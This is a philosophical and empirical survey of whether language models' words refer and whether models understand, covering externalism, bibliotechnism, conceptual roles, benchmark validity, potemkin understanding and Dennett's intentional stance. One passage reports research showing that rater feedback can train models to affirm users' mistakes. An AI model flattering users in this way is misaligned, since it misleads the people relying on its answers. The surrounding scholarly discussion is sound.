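Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so the one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. But his message is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, because the name he uses has a history that leads back to Peano.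 Ants that formed the same sentence by chance as they crawled would lack this history, like the ant that traced Churchill.

Putnam's examples concern words for kinds of things. If someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word refers to beeches because that is how her community, and especially its tree experts, uses it. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but been talking about different substances.

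The skeptic argued that a model receives only form, and that form does not determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that each "Peano" in the training text already belongs to a historical chain that leads back to Peano, and that the model, like Luke, need not know this. Bender and Koller had asked whether the octopus on the cable could learn which things the words stand for, but on an externalist view a word can refer even if its user never learns this. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who applied externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), stress that reference does not depend on how a network computes with a symbol either.

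Mandelkern and Linzen end with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen on which he reads and sends text, and which he gradually learns to use well. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is persuasive, but Izzy is a human being with wishes (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!"), and some readers may be responding to that.

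They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community, and that its ordinary conversational behaviour is some evidence that it does. Their argument works for names and words like "water", but it offers little help with "if" or "should". A word's history alone also cannot fix the reference of "that" or "those pieces", which have referred to many different things in the training text.

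### The missing intention

Kripke's chains require a person who picks up a name to "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. Without this condition, a man who liked the sound of "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor. David Kaplan held that intentions also determine which word a speaker has used. English has one word "racket" for sports equipment and another for a loud noise, and on Kaplan's view the speaker's intention decides which of them occurs in "He noticed a weird racket in the closet".

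Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demanding view that a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. In their example, Luke uses the name "Peano" to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he still refers to Peano, who did not prove it. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as her community does. Small children seem to have such intentions, although they could not explain what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have them.

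Koch and Pepp have both argued that a model can use a name to refer without intending to keep the name's earlier reference, as Millière and Buckner report. Koch thinks a model's design can replace this intention. Kripke required the intention to ensure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones, and training a network to reproduce the patterns of human text also ensures this. Pepp drops the requirement. She appeals to cases of involuntary reference and to the competence of children, and concludes that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on.

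Koch's proposal works well when a name has only one chain. But suppose a model outputs a biography that confuses an obscure chemist with a novelist of the same name. A person who made this mistake would probably have had one of the two women in mind. If only the model's design can settle the reference, there may be no fact about which of them a given sentence describes. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models' words may often have no determinate reference, since the training text comes from many communities, but they think human words have the same problem on a smaller scale.

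Stone and Stojnić add that people's words can mean something other than what they intend. In their example, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to get her medication at six. He points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The example shows that words and intentions can differ, but not that a sentence can have meaning without a speaker, because the doctor at least intended to give an instruction in English. To support that stronger conclusion, they appeal to the social conventions and mechanical processes behind ordinary human speech, which they think also account for the meaning of chatbot text.

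### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this idea into a theory of meaning called "bibliotechnism". According to this theory, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their output is derivative, in that it depends causally on words that people wrote and meant. For example, if a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it.

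Language models, however, produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use much simpler programs to explain how these sentences could inherit meaning. Suppose a program copies single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the order is a fluke, and they judge that the string as a whole means nothing. Now suppose another program takes a human sentence and swaps in a different name, producing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but they think it has meaning, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

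On Lederman and Mahowald's account, a model's new sentences have meaning if they are intelligible because the training text was intelligible. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar is not enough, since some grammatical strings are nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". A rough test of whether the output's intelligibility depends on the training text is to ask what would happen if that text had been different, since a model trained on gibberish would surely output gibberish.

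On this account, the assistant's explanation of the helium balloon can mean what it seems to mean even if no person wrote those sentences and the model doesn't know what a balloon is. But the account relies on intuitions about odd cases. Someone who thinks the sentence the random program produced by chance is a perfectly good English sentence will see no need to add intelligibility as a condition.

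### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald then present a difficulty for the library view. Using a prompt they quote in an earlier draft, they asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person under that name without revealing who it is. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, "played a critical role in the French Revolution", was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him that, the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

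The difficulty is greater when the thing itself is new. Suppose a model draws a house out of keyboard characters, names its crooked chimney "Dorrit", and adds that Dorrit leans to the left. No one could have referred to that chimney before the model drew it. In 2024, Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could do this kind of task, and argued from that assumption.

If the meaning of "Marion Starlight" is derivative, it must come from some other human source, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several. The person who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random program had produced the same prompt by luck, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. The model's makers may have intended its words to have their usual meanings, just as the makers of a thermometer give meaning to a reading that nobody has ever thought of.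 But if one team built a network to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same network as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. The raters in post-training are a third possible source, though Lederman and Mahowald suspect that a base model could do the task well enough without them.

Cappelen and Dever think the meaning of a model's output depends on what an interpreter could come to know from it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply, but they object that it attributes meaning too readily. If a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain", an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have produced an English word.

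The library view may have a simpler defense. Kripke himself allowed that a description can fix what a name refers to, as when the police call an unknown murderer "Jack the Ripper". The words around "Marion Starlight" get their meaning from human text, and perhaps together they pick out Robespierre. This works well for Dorrit, the only crooked chimney in the picture, but less well for Starlight, because much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. One could ask the model where Starlight was born. If it kept answering "Arras", Robespierre's birthplace, and got his other details right too, the easiest explanation would be that it intends the name for him. If its answers switched between the two men, there would be little reason to say that the name referred to either.

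Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists, who ascribe intentions wherever doing so explains behaviour well, can accept that explanation literally. The model would then be more like a librarian than a library. Pepp more modestly suggests a primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, which would not require full beliefs or intentions. One can also keep the library view for ordinary text and deny that the new names mean anything. The drawback is that the riddle would then be about nobody, even when a reader correctly guesses "Robespierre".

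### Meaning as a role among other words

Conceptual role semantics doesn't start from reference at all. It holds that the meaning of a word or concept lies in its connections with others, especially in inferences. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, give the example of a postage stamp, which people understand through its relations to letters, delivery, payment and the postal service. They also describe how a computer that has only whole numbers can handle fractions. It stores a/b as the pair (a, b) and follows two rules:

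(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

A system that represents fractions as pairs of numbers adds 1/2 and 1/3 by combining (1, 2) with (1, 3) to get (5, 6), which stands for 5/6. The first number in a pair means the numerator because of how the system uses it under its rules, not because of anything in the pair itself.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models learn roles of this kind from text. People use their concepts when they write, so text contains a lot of evidence about how those concepts are connected. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill also question the importance of reference, because "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning without clearly standing for anything in the world. A follower of Harnad could reply that "perpetual motion machine", like "zebra", gets its meaning from simpler words, and that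 some of those need a connection to things.

The fractions also show that roles restrict what a set of symbols could be about without settling it. Suppose an engineer reads each pair as the second number over the first, so that (1, 2) and (1, 3) stand for resistors of 2 and 3 ohms. The rule for "addition" now gives the resistance of the two in parallel, which is 6/5 of an ohm. The same pairs and rules are now about something else.

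Ned Block, who developed a version of conceptual role semantics, required conceptual roles to include perception and action as well as inference. A model that only receives and produces text has neither perception nor action in any straightforward sense. This objection has less force against assistants that take in images and operate tools. Millière and Buckner raise a further doubt, which applies even to models that take in images. The statistical correlations between words that a model learns from next-token training may only simulate the inferential roles Block had in mind.

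Another objection concerns holism, the view that every connection contributes to a word's meaning. If so, a change in any connection may change the meaning of everything. Someone who learns that stamps no longer need licking would mean something new by "stamp" and by "letter". No two people would mean quite the same thing, and neither would a person and a model. To avoid this, one could count only some connections as part of the meaning. A blog essay, *Language Models and Meaning*, argues that a model cannot do this, since text alone does not reveal that "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true by definition while "A scalpel is sharp" is a fact about scalpels. But the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone can draw this line in a principled way, so it seems unfair to demand it only of models. It may be better to settle for similar meanings instead of identical ones. Vectors suit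 that answer because they can be more or less close to each other.

### What training selects for

A model's words might refer even if nothing inside the model represents the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, is about whether the model's internal states represent it. A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, and causes alone cannot explain how. Flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but sometimes a bee does. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is mistaken when a bee triggers it. Training can give a neural network's states functions in a similar way.

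Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If many people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model reduces its training error by predicting that claim. Patrick Butlin has therefore doubted that pretraining alone can give internal states the function of tracking the world. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can. When raters mark down false answers, training favours the internal states that contribute to accurate ones, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. If they are right, grounding depends on a model's history of learning, and cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

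Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues instead that post-training adjusts a model's output but leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged. His evidence is that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities before developers introduced such training. Lederman and Mahowald similarly object that base models also produce text that seems to have meaning. Mollo and Millière can accept both observations. On their account, function depends on history, so a state could acquire a new function while changing very little, and a base model's words might still inherit their reference from human text.

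A more serious problem is that raters reward more than accuracy. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Training on such ratings would partly select for states that track what people like to hear. The argument is stronger where developers reward a model automatically, such as when its program passes a set of tests or it gets a sum right, because flattery doesn't affect the reward. No automatic check can determine whether zoos should close, so on that question training can select only for what the raters, or whoever instructs them, approve of.

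## The engineers' measure: understanding as reliable ability

Many engineers set aside these questions about reference and history and look only at what a system can do. To them, a system understands a subject if it can reliably answer questions about it, apply the answers to new cases, explain them and carry them over to related problems. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, classes such views as behaviourist because they judge understanding by observable competence rather than by particular mechanisms inside the system.

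### The case for the ability view

Engineers propose to judge whether a machine understands in the same way that a teacher judges a pupil. A physics teacher can't look inside a pupil's head to see whether he understands how a helium balloon moves in a car, but she can ask him questions. She can ask what the balloon does when the car brakes (it drifts backward) or turns left (it drifts left). She can also ask what happens, when the car accelerates, to a balloon full of carbon dioxide, which is heavier than air (it lurches back), or to the bubble in a spirit level on the dashboard (it moves forward). A pupil who has only memorised a sentence about helium will soon go wrong. If a pupil gets everything right and can say why, the teacher concludes that he understands, and nobody accuses her of overlooking what matters.

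Their main argument is that anything beyond this ability makes no difference that anyone could test. Suppose two systems would do equally well on every question anyone could put to them, and a skeptic claims that only one of them understands. That claim wouldn't help a hospital choose between them or a developer find faults to fix. The engineer can accept that one system might have something the other lacks, such as experience, and still say that she doesn't need the word "understand" for it. On her account, critics can refute a claim of understanding by finding questions in the subject that the system gets wrong.

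The psychologist Tomer Ullman objects in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that people do care how behaviour comes about. His example is a recording that wishes passers-by a nice day whenever a simple detector goes off. We may ignore the recording, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing. An engineer can agree and still identify understanding with an ability. The recording has only one sentence and would fail at the next turn of the conversation, so its mechanism matters because it limits what the recording can do. The ability she has in mind covers a whole range of situations, most of which will never arise, and any test is a small sample from that range.

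An engineer who defines understanding as reliable ability would have to say that Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up its replies, understands if it always gives the right answer. She can reply that nobody could build such a machine. Someone who still finds the conclusion absurd can treat right answers only as evidence of understanding, and would run the same experiments as she does.

### From GLUE to research mathematics

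Engineers have long put the word "understanding" in the names of their tests. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which appeared in 2018, is a benchmark, a standard set of questions with an answer key. Its tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Keller and Eisenmann recount that scores approached 100% much sooner than expected, beginning with BERT, an early transformer. Researchers published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and newer models soon reached the top of that too. In 2025, language models performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. By 2026, according to Nguyen, models could solve problems from research mathematics and converse in hundreds of languages. Millière and Buckner add that the leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level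 science, programming and several professions.

Few engineers would now say that BERT understood English, although it did well on GLUE, a test of language understanding. BERT could not hold a conversation, follow instructions or explain its answers, so GLUE had tested too little of what an English speaker can do. Engineers criticise skeptics for tending to decide after each success that the task never required understanding. Their own judgement of BERT may look similar, but it fits their account of understanding as reliable ability. Likewise, an olympiad medal is good evidence of an ability to solve olympiad problems and weaker evidence of anything else.

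### What a score is evidence of

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. A fluent speaker who makes grammatical mistakes when drunk still knows the grammar of her language. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models, which can pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure or fail it despite having that competence.

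A model can succeed without competence through contamination, which occurs when the questions, or others very like them, were in its training text. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a possible sign of this in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The models did worse on the 2025 papers than on those of 2024, though the later problems seem to have been no harder, since human contestants did better on them. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had been online long enough to get into the training data.

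A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach. A test set in which all the cows stood in fields would not have revealed this. A high score therefore supports a claim about a general ability only if the model did not train on the questions and learned what they were meant to test.

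Even a fresh test without shortcuts may be valid for people and not for models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why with some simple mathematics. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant string x the value 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. For the concept of a haiku, x may be a poem or a definition. Only one interpretation, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, F(h), is small. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all his haikus wrong in the same way, and a single question can expose him. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

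if f is in F(h), and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A good exam contains a keystone, so a person who passes it must have the concept right. But a model may interpret the concept in a way that no person would, agreeing with f\* on every exam question and differing from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if models can misinterpret a concept only in the ways people do. Nobody has shown that models are limited in this way, and there is some reason to doubt it. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, compares models with other populations for which scientists have devised such tests, including animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It suggests that the models' successes and failures do not resemble those of any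 of these groups.

### Altered stories about false beliefs

Psychologists test whether children can keep track of what other people believe, an ability they call theory of mind. In one test, a story describes a bag full of popcorn that is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see into it, reads the label. Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 handled stories like this about as well as nine-year-olds. The model gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of coming next after the words "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski argued that one must either credit the model with theory of mind or admit that the tests do not measure it.

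Ullman changed the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, or so that the question was about someone who knew the truth. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label. The probability was 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. He also altered four versions of a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

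Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than they do in an average. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the times tables, and nobody should say it has mastered 99% of multiplication. He also rejects Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for children without being valid for a machine. Children hear far less language than a model is trained on, and we have reason to think their minds work differently.

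The model's answers also depended on details that should not matter. With the transparent bag and the ending "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported that it favoured chocolate, because an accidental second space between two sentences in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, then found that GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on stories with transparent containers. To find out which step in the reasoning went wrong, they took 14 such stories, added one piece of information at a time, and sampled 20 answers per story from each model. Guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

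| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

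Stressing that the container was see-through made no difference. GPT-4 improved greatly when the story said that the character recognised the contents, but much less when it said that she recognised what was on the label, so the story's extra length can't explain the gain. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match familiar wording, since their versions were no closer to the classic story than Ullman's were. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the errors to a model trained on text never having seen a transparent bag. That explanation fits only some of the results, because GPT-4 missed a later step, from looking at a thing to knowing what it is. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that this step is arguably part of theory of mind itself, so GPT-4 seems to have had only part of that ability.

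They also mention a separate study in which human participants did relatively poorly on the transparent version too. This weakens the claim in Ullman's title that the alterations are "trivial".

OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 that Pi and colleagues were testing before they could finish, and GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so these results don't show whether the models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes. A perfect score on Ullman's stories would be hard to interpret, because they have been public since 2023 and may well be in the training text. Ullman anticipated this problem in a footnote.

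### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkin understanding in 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They first asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and marked 94.2% of the definitions as correct. They then asked the models to classify examples, write new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. To avoid memorised material, the researchers used poems from competitions held after the models' training ended. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

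When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at writing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. The models also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The researchers report this as a rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate, so that a score of 1 would correspond to guessing on a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o, for example, explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

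That last answer suggests inconsistency rather than a consistent mistake like the 5-8-5 haiku. To check, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out reasoning before they answer, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

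The reasoning models lost this advantage on another test. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers, and correctly answered that the two were third cousins. When grading, it marked that answer wrong. On the same doubled scale, the average for all the models was 0.62, with o3-mini at 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.50.

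These results weaken the inference from a good explanation to understanding, which the physics teacher partly relied on. But Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such errors. This is convincing for the ABAB poem but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which many students can define and then fail to spot in a messy story about a relationship. A correct definition may therefore be a weak keystone even for humans. The researchers added classification questions to the keystone and found that models which passed the longer test did only modestly better on further questions. This is a good answer for the models, but a comparison with students would have made it much stronger.

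The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to models from late 2026. The trend is also hard to guess, because reasoning models had almost eliminated one kind of inconsistency but did no better than average, or only slightly better, on the other.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles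 involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. The researchers generally took 25 answers per model at each level of difficulty.

Models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but worse on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When the prompt included the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to carry it out, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same difficulty.

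Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most embarrassing error he pointed out was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The checking program had marked every model wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also quoted a model that cut short a Tower of Hanoi solution to avoid making it too long, which looks more like a decision about format than a failure to see the pattern. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

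In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, which might have hit length limits. They pointed out that the remaining failures happened early. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, well short of any limit.

A steady rate of small slips can't explain this, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slips must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. A steady rate can look like a sudden collapse, since a solver that gets 99% of its moves right will finish the 5-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time but the 8-disk puzzle (255 moves) only 8% of the time. But Claude solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, which would require getting about 99.8% of its moves right. At that rate it should also have solved the 8-disk puzzle 60% of the time, and its actual success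 rate was far lower.

The two sides also disagree about what the puzzle was supposed to measure. Lawsen takes a correct program as proof that the model understands the solution. Shojaee and colleagues fairly answer that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They add that using a tool does not show comprehension, and cite Searle's Chinese room. But Searle's argument also applies to their own test, because in the room he follows the rules by hand, one step at a time. If his argument works, a flawless list of 255 moves would not show comprehension either.

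Their best evidence is River Crossing with three pairs, which Lawsen's criticism does not apply to. It can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four, though it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web. If so, the model's success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how much work it took. But people also find River Crossing tricky, and again nobody tested how well they do.

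The models on both sides date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it is unknown whether a late-2026 model would show the same collapse, or at what point. Either way, an assistant that can run its own programs could solve the Tower of Hanoi without listing any moves, but Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled out this approach.

### Human errors, side demands and degrees

Defenders of the models often point out that people make similar mistakes and still count as able to reason. Most people are more likely to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion. For example, "All mammals breathe air, dolphins breathe air, so dolphins are mammals" may sound fine, but the same reasoning would make parrots mammals. People also struggle to work out which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, but find it easy when the rule is about under-age drinkers. Psychologists call these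 content effects. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models on both kinds of task, and that models were less confident on the problems that took people longer.

This shows that sensitivity to content doesn't by itself rule out reasoning. It is less helpful for judging the failures with the transparent bag or the ABAB poem, unless people turn out to fail on those tasks in the same way and about as often as models do.

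Another reply is that a failure may come from some side demand of the task. A child may know what Sam believes and still get lost in a long question. Pi and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and the 255 moves are a plausible case of it. But one can blame any failure on a side demand. The explanation is convincing only if removing the demand restores performance, as it did for GPT-4 when the story mentioned recognition.

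Finally, understanding comes in degrees, but under the definition of potemkin understanding, any departure from f\* means that the concept has not been understood, even if it is one borderline rhyme in a thousand. Nguyen prefers to describe understanding as a spectrum, but notes that models are spread along it very unevenly. People usually progress from easy problems to hard ones, whereas a model may solve research problems in mathematics and still state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Some researchers call this "jagged" intelligence. It makes a single grade for "how much the model understands" nearly useless, so it is better to say which parts of a subject the model can handle and under what conditions.

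### When errors do count against understanding

Ullman's multiplication example is helpful here if we look at the wrong answer itself. Suppose two people are asked for the product of 213 and 261, which is 55,593, and each gets it wrong. The one who writes 55,583 has probably made a slip in adding up, and will find it if told to check. The one who writes 21 doesn't know what multiplication is, however well he recites the tables, though a count of errors would score the two the same.

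Suppose someone asks the assistant in the invented conversation what the balloon does when the car brakes, and it answers that the balloon drifts forward. This might be a slip. But if it answers "forward" for braking, for a left turn and for carbon dioxide, yet gets each of them right when the question no longer resembles the famous puzzle, then its answers depend on the wording rather than on the air pressure in the car. That pattern is strong evidence against understanding, for engineers as much as for skeptics, because the ability is missing. Testers can look for it by changing a detail that matters while keeping the familiar wording, and by rewording the question without changing any detail that matters. It also helps to remove demands unrelated to the ability being tested, ask the system to check its answer, and give people the same questions.

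By this standard, the evidence against GPT-3.5 is strong. It kept answering according to the label after four changes that should have reversed its answer, and it changed its answer because of an extra space that should have made no difference. The evidence against GPT-4 is mixed, since it gave most of the right answers once one fact was added. The ABAB poem is a fairly clear failure of understanding, because GPT-4o had the definition, needed to supply only one word, and could tell afterwards that the word was wrong. The long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi test careful execution more than understanding of the puzzle.

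Sometimes a model's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has learned a rule or many special cases, and studies of its internal mechanisms can help to decide. For an engineer, these studies are useful for predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

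## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Some philosophers give prediction a bigger role than engineers do. They hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by ascribing beliefs to it. The idea owes most to Daniel Dennett, who began to develop it in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system, which a chess computer can illustrate. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's moves from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics. In principle this always works, but nobody could finish the calculation before the computer moved. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the computer works as its makers intended and predicts its moves from the program. This is quicker but fails if a part is broken. Someone who takes the intentional stance ignores the circuits and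 the program, assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what a sensible player would do. Dennett remarks in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three candidates in a position with 30.

For a language model, the physical stance would mean following the electric currents in thousands of chips. A simple design-stance description, that the model outputs likely continuations of text, is true of a base model, but an observer would have to do the model's arithmetic to find out which continuations are likely. Suppose the observer instead assumes that the assistant believes helium balloons drift forward in an accelerating car, and that it wants to answer a question about this. The observer can then predict the gist of its replies to many different wordings of the question in a second or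 two.

The assumption that a system has beliefs might predict its behaviour and still be just a useful fiction. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. The Earth pulls on every part of a chair, but one can work out whether the chair will tip over by treating its weight as if it acted at a single point. No special bit of matter sits at that point. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. He thinks beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, and calls this "mild realism". Jerry Fodor held the stronger view that there are structures in the brain that correspond to beliefs, while Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist.

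Dennett makes the claim more exact with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send a description of the bars and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, enough for all 900 dots. If describing the bars takes 50 bits and 9 dots are wrong, the whole message takes 140. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody has thought of that description. With a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code could still send the exceptions in about 730 bits. With half of them wrong at random, no code would save anything, so there would no longer be a real pattern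 by Dennett's test.

Beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour. "She thinks the shop shuts at six" is a short description of her hurrying at half past five, telling a friend not to bother at seven, and many other things she does. It can describe a real pattern even if she sometimes dawdles. So an odd answer from a language model doesn't refute the claim that it has a belief, just as a few stray dots don't stop the bars from being a pattern.

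### Interpretationism

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave this view a precise form in 2025, which Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, adopt as their starting point. In slightly different words:

A system has a given set of beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has that set predicts its actions sufficiently well.

The "if" makes good prediction enough for belief. S doesn't need a brain, and nobody has to find a part of S that corresponds to each belief. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that even very simple creatures may have beliefs on this view. The "only if" rules out systems whose behaviour is too erratic to predict well, whatever is inside them.

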